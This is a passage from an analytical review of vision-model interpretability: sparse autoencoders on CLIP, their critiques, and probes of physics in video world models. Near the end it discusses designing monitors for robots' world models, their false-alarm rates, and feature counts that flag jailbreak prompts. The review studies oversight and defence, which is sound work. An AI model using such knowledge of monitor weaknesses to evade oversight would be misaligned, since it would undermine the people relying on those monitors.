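The gain is 0.0044, and all these losses are close to chance. Guessing uniformly among 1,000 classes gives a loss of ln 1000 = 6.908, and CLIP's 6.7622 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.116% for the correct class, against 0.1% for guessing. CLIP is a much better classifier than that, so the evaluation probably left out a scaling step. CLIP normally multiplies its similarity scores by about 100 before turning them into probabilities. If the correct caption scores 0.30 and a wrong one 0.20, the correct one is about 22,000 times as probable with scaling, but only 1.1 times as probable without it. The steering paper's appendix lists CLIP's loss as about 3.41 in one table and 6.762 in another, so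 the scale does seem to have varied.

A gain of 0.0044 could therefore matter more than it seems, or it could leave every classification unchanged. Comparing accuracy with and without the SAE would distinguish these cases, but the Prisma paper reports only the loss.

At layer 7 of DINO, the loss fell from 1.8854 to 1.8694, which raises the typical probability of the correct class from about 15.2% to 15.4%. This drop in loss is almost four times as large as CLIP's, but the recovery is only 100.3% because zeroing the layer increases the loss far more in DINO. The recovery ratio is least informative when zeroing a component barely changes the loss. For the output of CLIP's last MLP, a drop of about 0.003 produces a recovery of 136%.

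Joseph's team suggests that the SAE removes noise, but does not establish the mechanism. Another possibility is that an SAE trained on ImageNet shifts vectors towards patterns common in ImageNet, which would help on a test that uses ImageNet's classes. Testing the SAEs on other kinds of images would help distinguish between these explanations. The effect also depends on which SAE is used, since the ReLU version at the same CLIP layer raised the loss to 6.7853.

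### Steerability

To steer a feature, Joseph's team set its activation to a chosen strength on every token and let CLIP finish its computation. They compared the resulting image vector with the text vectors of 5,000 words and turned the similarities into probabilities. The steerability score adds up the squared changes:

S = average over images of Σᵥ (p̃(v) − p(v))²

Here p(v) and p̃(v) are the probabilities of word *v* before and after steering. A feature scores close to 1 if steering it moves nearly all the probability to one word, and about 1/*n* if steering it spreads the probability evenly over *n* words. The threshold of 0.10 therefore corresponds to about ten words.

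In the layer 11 ReLU SAE, 1,322 of the 12,000 features tested (11%) passed the threshold. About 100 moved almost everything to a single word, such as "dragon". The paper acknowledges that the score does not account for meaning. A feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally can score as well as one that promotes two synonyms. One feature promoted "sand", "desert" and "beach" with none dominant, probably because the vocabulary had no word for its concept.

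The test used a strength of 150, and higher strengths changed nothing. After layer 11, only a normalisation and a linear map remain before CLIP's output, so a feature this strong far outweighs the image's effect on that output. The score at that layer therefore mostly measures whether the feature's direction is close to some word's vector, and gives little information about what activates the feature in real photographs.

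The main comparison was with CLIP's own neurons. The team sampled a quarter of the features (about 12,000) and a quarter of the neurons (192) at layer 11. The features could reach about 550 of the 5,000 words, and the neurons about 50. Per 100 units, neurons reached about 26 words and features about 5, though part of this difference is expected because a larger sample contains more duplicates. An SAE offers a researcher many more directions to choose from, but showing that its training found especially good ones would require a comparison with 12,000 other directions, such as random mixtures of neurons.

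### Suppressing hair colour, backgrounds and text

The steering paper also tests whether removing features can correct CLIP's mistakes. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the task is to classify gender without being misled by blond hair. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto landscapes, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds regardless of the background. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the combination of class and misleading attribute where it does worst.

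Joseph's team set to zero every feature that was, on average, more active by some margin on images with the misleading attribute than on images without it. They chose the margin using validation images.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 77.78% to 81.11% on CelebA (layers 7 and 8) and from 22.43% to 24.61% on Waterbirds (layer 2). Judging by the steps between the reported percentages, the worst groups contain 180 and 642 images, so about six and 14 more images were classified correctly.

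The CelebA result is small but consistent. Of the 58 combinations of layer and SAE, 40 improved worst-group accuracy and none reduced it. Removing random features never helped, and removing CLIP's own neurons by the same rule gained at most two correctly classified images. On Waterbirds, only five of 36 combinations improved worst-group accuracy and two reduced it. The paper's summary table overstates layer 2's result because it combines one SAE's worst-group accuracy with another's overall accuracy. It lists 71.95% overall accuracy beside 24.61% worst-group accuracy, but the SAE that reached 24.61% had an overall accuracy of 68.99%, barely above the original 68.81%.

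When the team allowed accuracy on the other groups to fall by up to 4%, the best results rose to 86.67% on CelebA and 36.6% on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds result is still worse than guessing at random between the two kinds of bird.

The third test was defence against typographic attacks. The team found the features involved by comparing images with and without added text, then adding any features with similar directions. This gave 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary. The table gives CLIP's accuracy on three benchmarks of attacked images. Defense-Prefix, the strongest earlier method, adds a learned token before the class name on the text side of CLIP.

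| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska et al. |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| SAE features removed | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

The paper's abstract calls this state-of-the-art. On its own, the SAE method leads on one of the three benchmarks, by one point. The combination leads on the Materzyńska benchmark and ties for first on the other two, which makes sense because the two defences act on different halves of CLIP. Removing the features lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images by 0.7 percentage points. This defence is the most useful of the three results, and it needs no hand labelling because software can add the text.

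### Do SAEs beat simpler methods?

In March 2025, a month before these papers, the Google DeepMind team that Nanda leads announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had trained classifiers to detect harmful requests to a language model and tested them on kinds of jailbreak that were not in the training data. A linear probe was almost perfect. A classifier using a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had apparently discarded relevant information.

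Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to help with exploring unexplained failures. The SAE features had revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, which a probe could have exploited. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simple methods when they looked for spurious correlations of this kind.

This criticism applies to the CelebA and Waterbirds tests. Joseph's team needed images labelled for hair colour and background to select the features. Anyone with those labels can train a linear probe and remove its direction from CLIP's activations, which takes less compute than training an SAE. The steering paper compares SAE features with neurons, which are a weaker baseline than a linear probe.

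Later work compared SAEs with simpler methods on vision models, with mixed results. In *SwordBench*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) tested many ways of finding a concept's direction in CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP, on datasets that included CelebA and Waterbirds. A linear support vector machine, a kind of probe, separated the concepts best. But removing its direction also affected predictions on images that lacked the concept, and SAE methods often affected those predictions less. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Pach and colleagues in which SAE directions beat the difference between class averages, another simple baseline, at adding and removing concepts. The case against SAEs is therefore weaker for steering vision models than for classifying text. None of these studies reran Joseph's tests with a probe.

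### Do the features mean anything?

A more basic objection is that SAEs may score well without learning meaningful features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data with known features. In the more realistic of two settings, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best, Top-K, recovered 43%. So high explained variance, which Joseph's team reports for most of its SAEs, is weak evidence that the features are real.

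Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on language models while holding parts of each SAE at or near their random starting values. The best of these scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. For editing the model's behaviour, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72 respectively. They then compared Joseph's released CLIP SAEs, from layers 3, 5, 7 and 9, with random SAEs of the same design. They viewed images from several levels of each feature's activation, much as Joseph had recommended in 2024. Some trained features at layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, so the difference was "not always sharp". They judged the images by eye and gave no scores for this comparison.

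Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found a clearer difference. They matched the features of CLIP and DINOv2 SAEs to concepts that people had labelled, then made pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly was plain or striped. A feature that represents stripes should respond to that change. Their two measures reliably separated trained SAEs from untrained ones, and no other metric they tried did. Training therefore teaches a vision SAE something about the concepts people use, even if common metrics fail to detect it.

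They also found that larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably when only the attribute changed. Moderate sizes gave the best balance. Joseph's SAEs all have 64 features per dimension, so they cannot be used to test whether a smaller dictionary would have worked better.

Automatic measures of interpretability also have problems. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had a language model guess a feature's concept from captions of image patches, then predict the feature's activation on other images. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations never exceeded 0.43 across 27 combinations of SAE, vision model and dataset, although the SAEs reconstructed the original vectors well. The low correlations may partly be due to the captions, which lose visual detail. The score correlated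 moderately with human judgement (0.62), but that check covered two features and 14 images.

Interpreting a feature by looking at the patches where it is active can mislead, because attention moves information between patches and the evidence for the feature may lie elsewhere in the image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) tested this on a larger CLIP model by starting from a blank image and adding patches back. Adding the patches with the most estimated influence first restored the feature's activation faster than adding the most active patches first.

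Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, measured both the interpretability and the steerability of 65,536 features in another CLIP SAE. To test steerability, they activated one feature at a time and had a vision-language model describe a blank white image. About 19% of the features scored above average on both measures. If the two were unrelated, the share would be 17%, so a feature with a clear meaning is only slightly more likely than others to steer the model. The SAE also lacked many concepts that a user might want, including 27% to 45% of those in two sets derived from ImageNet, which the SAE was trained on.

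Kulkarni and colleagues replaced the weakest features with ones trained to represent concepts chosen in advance, which raised interpretability by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5% on average. This method loses some of the appeal of SAEs for vision, because users can only request concepts that already have names. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) instead trains CLIP itself to have sparse representations from the start.

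## Video models and later work, 2025 to 2026

After the CLIP work, Joseph turned from still images to video. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (February 2026) lists Joseph first, followed by Quentin Garrido, Randall Balestriero, Matthew Kowal, Thomas Fel, Shahab Bakhtiari, Blake Richards and Mike Rabbat. Joseph and colleagues published a revised version that July at ICML, a machine learning conference.

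A world model is a learned system that represents an environment well enough internally to support prediction or planning. A video model that predicts where a ball will roll could work in at least two ways. It might keep a short list of variables, such as the ball's speed and direction, and reuse them for every task, as a video game's physics engine does. Or it might use separate computations for separate tasks. Cognitive scientists have long debated the same question about people, and Joseph's team wanted to know which description fits video models.

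They studied V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, two families of vision transformers trained on unlabelled video with parts hidden. In V-JEPA 2, a token covers a 16-pixel square over two consecutive frames, so a clip of 16 frames at 224 × 224 pixels becomes 8 × 196 = 1,568 tokens. An encoder turns the visible tokens into vectors, and a second network, the predictor, estimates the vectors of the hidden or future tokens. VideoMAE-v2 is trained to reconstruct the hidden pixels instead, which encourages it to keep visual detail. The team froze the trained encoders and examined every layer.

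### Where physics becomes readable

At each layer, Joseph and colleagues averaged the patch tokens into one vector and trained a linear probe on it. The first task was to tell possible videos from impossible ones in IntPhys, a set of paired computer-rendered scenes. In the impossible version, an object might vanish or a cube might turn into a cone. Psychologists test infants similarly. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes one test in which a board moves through the spot where a glass is hidden, which surprises many six-month-olds.

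Probe accuracy in V-JEPA 2 was near chance in the early layers, then rose to about 85–95% roughly a third of the way through the network. Joseph's team named this transition the Physics Emergence Zone. Accuracy peaked in the middle third and fell towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 model showed a similar transition, but the smaller ones did not show it reliably.

These scores depend heavily on the scoring method. In *PEZ Reproduction*, an independent attempt to repeat the work on V-JEPA 2 Large, Leesangoh reached 100% at layer 8 when comparing the two versions of a scene. When the probe judged each clip alone, accuracy was 73.6% at that layer and never exceeded 76.9%. Joseph's own ablation experiments start from 78.3%, so the higher figures probably come from comparing matched clips, which is easier because the clips share everything except the violation.

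To find out which physical quantities the models represent, the team rendered 392 clips of a single ball seen from above, covering eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions. Speed was readable from the earliest layers, but direction became reliably readable only in the Physics Emergence Zone. Leesangoh found the same pattern. The probe's R², the share of the variation it predicts, was already 0.90 for speed at layer 0. For direction, it rose from 0.33 at layer 0 to 0.82 at layer 8, peaked at 0.88 and ended slightly lower at 0.84. Leesangoh had to guess several details that the paper omits, such as how to combine the time steps, and found no single method that reproduced the acceleration results as well as those for horizontal and vertical velocity.

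Acceleration was readable early too, which Joseph's team takes as evidence that the models do not first compute velocity and then derive acceleration from it. The data cannot establish this, because every ball in the 280 acceleration clips starts at rest and speeds up at a constant rate *a*. After time *t*, its speed is *at* and it has travelled ½*at*². In a clip lasting two-thirds of a second, a ball with an acceleration of 6 m/s² reaches 4 m/s and covers 1.33 metres. Doubling the acceleration doubles both the speed and the distance, so a probe could predict acceleration perfectly from average speed. In clips where the balls start at different speeds, average speed alone would no longer determine acceleration.

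The transition does not seem to be a general effect of depth. The team found it when they probed for whether a video's frames were in the right order, but not when they probed for ImageNet classes or the number of objects in a scene. Direction followed the same depth pattern in CLEVRER, a set of videos with several moving objects, though the probes for individual objects were much weaker there, with R² of at most about 0.35.

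Patch-level probes show that some information about direction exists in the early layers, but it is tied to particular places in the frame. When Joseph's team trained a probe on one half of the frame and tested it on the other, it worked well only from around layer 8. From there on, even a single patch token can carry enough information to recover the direction. The zone therefore looks more like the point where direction becomes available across the frame than the point where the network first detects motion. The team compares this to the primate visual cortex, where an early area detects motion locally and a later one pools it over space.

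### How a circular code works

A single number represents an angle poorly, because 359° and 1° are almost the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the scale. A circular code uses two numbers instead, (cos θ, sin θ). Motion to the right is (1, 0) and motion upwards is (0, 1).

Turning a ball's represented direction from right, (1, 0), to up, (0, 1), requires changing both numbers together. Raising only the second to 1 gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle and points at 45°, and raising it to 5 still gives only 79°. Lowering only the first to 0 gives (0, 0), which has no direction. If one number stays fixed, the only other point on the circle is a mirror image, such as 180° − θ when the sine is unchanged.

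The team found neurons in V-JEPA 2's MLPs that fit this description. Each responds most to a preferred direction φ, with an activation close to

b + g cos(θ − φ) = b + g(cos φ cos θ + sin φ sin θ)

where *b* is a baseline and *g* is the strength of the tuning. A neuron's activation is thus a mixture of the two coordinates, and the neurons' preferred directions cover the full circle.

Changing both coordinates was still not enough to steer the direction. To see how widely the network spreads this information, the team trained a probe, removed the dimensions it used and trained another on what remained, repeating until the probes failed. They estimate that direction takes up 40 to 50 dimensions in the Physics Emergence Zone and up to 80 near the output.

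A toy example shows why small edits fail. If 25 copies of the circular code all point right and a probe adds them up, turning one copy upwards gives (24, 1), or 2.4°. Turning 20 gives (5, 20), or 76°, still 14° short of straight up. In the real experiment, steering layer 8 with 20 probes reduced the average error against the target direction from 82.9° to 11.9°, while one to five probes left it above 50°. In the ICML abstract, Joseph and colleagues say this takes "orders of magnitude more" dimensions than language models need, though 80 against one is just under two orders.

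A separate probe, trained on different videos from the steering probes, measured the result. This rules out an edit that changes only the readings of the probes used to make it. But the test does not show that V-JEPA 2 would now predict that the ball moves upwards. Passing the edited vectors to the model's predictor and checking its output would test that more directly.

### Do the models lack a compact physics state?

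Joseph's team concludes that the models have no compact, reusable physics state like that of a physics engine. One of its arguments is that if the models used direction to judge whether an event is possible, the probes for direction and possibility should rely on some of the same dimensions, and they do not appear to. At layer 8, the direction subspace has 136 of the 1,024 available dimensions and captures 12.9% of the subspace for possible and impossible events, close to the 13.3% (136/1,024) that a random subspace of that size would capture.

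Low overlap could also come from the measurement. The two sets of probes were trained on very different videos, and many different sets of weights in 1,024 dimensions can fit a few hundred clips. Training two direction probes on separate sets of clips and measuring their overlap would help check this. If two probes for the same property also overlapped no more than chance, the comparison would provide little evidence about whether the tasks share variables.

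The dimension counts also differ between analyses. The steering experiment needed 25 pairs of probe directions, or 50 dimensions, to exhaust the direction information at layer 8, compared with 136 in the overlap analysis. Some of the extra dimensions may belong to related quantities. For example, a ball's horizontal velocity is its speed times cos θ, so it helps predict cos θ even after the original direction code has been removed. A network could compute with a low-dimensional variable and still store it in many correlated forms.

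A more general problem with relying on probes is that they show only that information is present. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) compared a small JEPA trained on fluid simulations with control networks that never saw real physics. Probes recovered fluid quantities from two of the controls at least as well as from the trained model. Joseph's team does not report a comparison with an untrained video model, which would be most useful for the quantities readable from the first layer.

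The team used ablations to test which computations the information depends on. Within the Physics Emergence Zone, they blocked attention to nearby tokens, rescaled the remaining attention weights and measured the probes' performance again. They counted distance in time in steps of two frames, so each clip has eight steps.

| Attention blocked | Direction R² | IntPhys accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
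|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Within 3 patches and 1 time step, combined | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

The team interprets this to mean that local attention is a shared mechanism supporting both tasks. The term "local" fits the third row only loosely, since blocking three steps in either direction removes 44 of the 64 possible pairs of time steps. The experiments also lack a comparison that blocks the same amount of distant attention, or the same attention in other layers.

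The last row is better evidence against a shared variable than the geometry is. A linear probe can read almost no direction there, but the IntPhys probe does about as well as in the second row, where direction is nearly intact. The IntPhys probe therefore does not need direction to be linearly readable.

The scores in the table come from probes, so they show that local attention helps produce the information, but not whether the model uses it in its own predictions. Joseph's team came closest to testing this when they trained new V-JEPA predictors on each layer of the encoder and measured their surprise at impossible events. Layers in the middle third worked best, but layer 0 also did well, probably because a new predictor can learn some of the missing computation itself. The results are therefore evidence against a physics state that is easy to find and edit, but weaker evidence that no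 compact state exists.

### Other models and harder videos

Joseph's team left out video diffusion models, which generate a video by removing noise in many steps. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) probed these models by running the generation process backwards from a real video and training probes on the internal states along the way. The best diffusion model averaged 81.27% across IntPhys and a similar benchmark, against 71.36% for V-JEPA 2 Large. Probes on the compressed video that goes into the network performed at chance, so the network itself must make the information readable, evidently without needing V-JEPA's training objective.

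Results were much weaker on harder videos. In *What, Where, and How*, Musa, Forghani and colleagues (2026), with Joseph as fourth of six authors, probed V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 on IntPhys 2, which has more complex and varied scenes, and found both near chance. On the same benchmark, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) got 57.9% for V-JEPA 2 Giant and 49.2% for VideoMAE-v2 Giant in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*. The jump in the original paper may therefore depend on simple scenes, or on cues that do not carry over to complex ones.

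Musa and colleagues had more success with camera motion, which probes decoded best at 60–70% of the models' depth. They also steered the representation along a curve through the vectors of successive moments, which gave smoother sequences than a straight line did. In the circular code, a straight line can go wrong because it leaves the circle. Its midpoint is (0.5, 0.5) between right and up, and (0, 0) between right and left.

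Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, reports that a single direction is enough to change whether a small VideoMAE represents an event as possible. The evidence is limited because Alam added a probe's weight vector to the activations and measured the effect with the same probe, so its score had to rise. Alam also concludes that the effect is specific to the early and middle layers because edits after layer 5 changed nothing, but the probe was at layer 5, which later edits cannot affect.

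### Monitoring a robot's world model

A companion paper, *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models: Toward Safe Embodied AI*, uses the same experiments to argue for safety monitoring. According to the abstract on Mila's website, a robot that misjudges a trajectory, force or contact can do immediate and possibly irreversible harm, a different kind of failure from a language model's. Developers increasingly use video world models to perceive a robot's surroundings and anticipate what will happen, but mostly evaluate them by their behaviour on benchmarks. The paper argues that people should understand what such a model represents before they trust it in a robot.

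It proposes three checks to run while the robot is operating. Monitors should examine intermediate layers, because physical information weakens towards the output. They should combine many features, because no single feature carries the direction of motion. They could also track local attention in the Physics Emergence Zone, because damaging it degrades physical information.

The abstract names these as targets but does not report a working monitor, and none of the follow-up studies above built one. The closest test used a simpler signal, V-JEPA 2's prediction error, which researchers often treat as a measure of surprise. Hristov and colleagues rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. The ball then either stopped at platform height or kept falling, so stopping was normal over the platform and impossible over the gap. In both cases, the model's average error was higher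 when the ball stopped than when it kept falling. An alarm based on this error, with its threshold chosen on separate clips, flagged about 69% of the normal events, including every ball that came to rest on the platform.

This is a reason to look for a better signal inside the model, as the companion paper suggests, but the IntPhys probes would not be accurate enough either. If a probe is right 78% of the time on both normal and dangerous events, and one event in 1,000 is dangerous, it would raise about 280 false alarms for every correct one.

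IntPhys also poorly represents the failures that motivate the argument. It tests impossible events, such as a cube turning into a cone, which a robot will not encounter. The robot needs a warning when its model has misjudged an ordinary event, such as how hard a gripper will press on a glass. Joseph and colleagues list contact and force inference among the things their experiments did not isolate. A convincing test would record a robot's mistakes and check whether a monitor on the middle layers predicts them earlier, or with fewer false alarms, than prediction error does.

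### Returning to the problems of 2024

Joseph also contributed to four papers that relate to problems from the 2024 posts, each with a different first author. ML Anthology lists Joseph as second of four authors, after Ryota Takatsuki, on *Decoding Vision Transformers: The Diffusion Steering Lens* (2025). The logit lens had assigned every patch to one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The new method uses an image generator to turn internal vectors into pictures, so it doesn't need a fixed set of labels. The generator may add plausible details that the vector does not contain, so a researcher still has to check the picture by intervening in the model.

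*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2026), by Thomas Fel and colleagues, with Joseph seventh of 11 authors, explores the idea that DINO might divide images into categories that no human language has. It proposes that the model's concepts have a Minkowski geometry. The Minkowski sum of two sets contains every point made by adding a member of one to a member of the other. If one set runs from cat to dog and the other from brown to white, their sum includes a brown cat, a white dog and everything in between. An SAE instead represents each concept as a direction that can have any strength. If the proposal is right, a concept is better described as a region with boundaries, and moving far along an SAE direction can leave the region where that direction has its usual meaning.

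*Sparse CLIP*, by Chuan Qin and colleagues (Joseph is third of five authors), builds sparsity into CLIP's training, so the sparse features are the model's own representation rather than an SAE's reconstruction of it. Researchers have to train a new model to get these features, so the method does not help them explain one already in use.

*From Noise to Narrative* (2025), by Praneet Suresh and colleagues, again with Joseph third of five, reports in its abstract that transformers activate more SAE features as their input becomes less structured, and that even pure noise reliably activates features with recognisable meanings. An active feature that usually responds to dogs therefore doesn't prove that the input contains a dog. Steering confirmed that the features activated by noise still affect the model. The paper also found that patterns of active features can predict when a model's output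 will contain hallucinations. *At the Edge of Understanding*, also on Joseph's publication list at Mila, reports that language models similarly activate more features in response to typos and jailbreak prompts, and uses this increase to measure how far a prompt lies from the training data. A monitor for video models could try the same measure, which needs no labelled examples of impossible physics.
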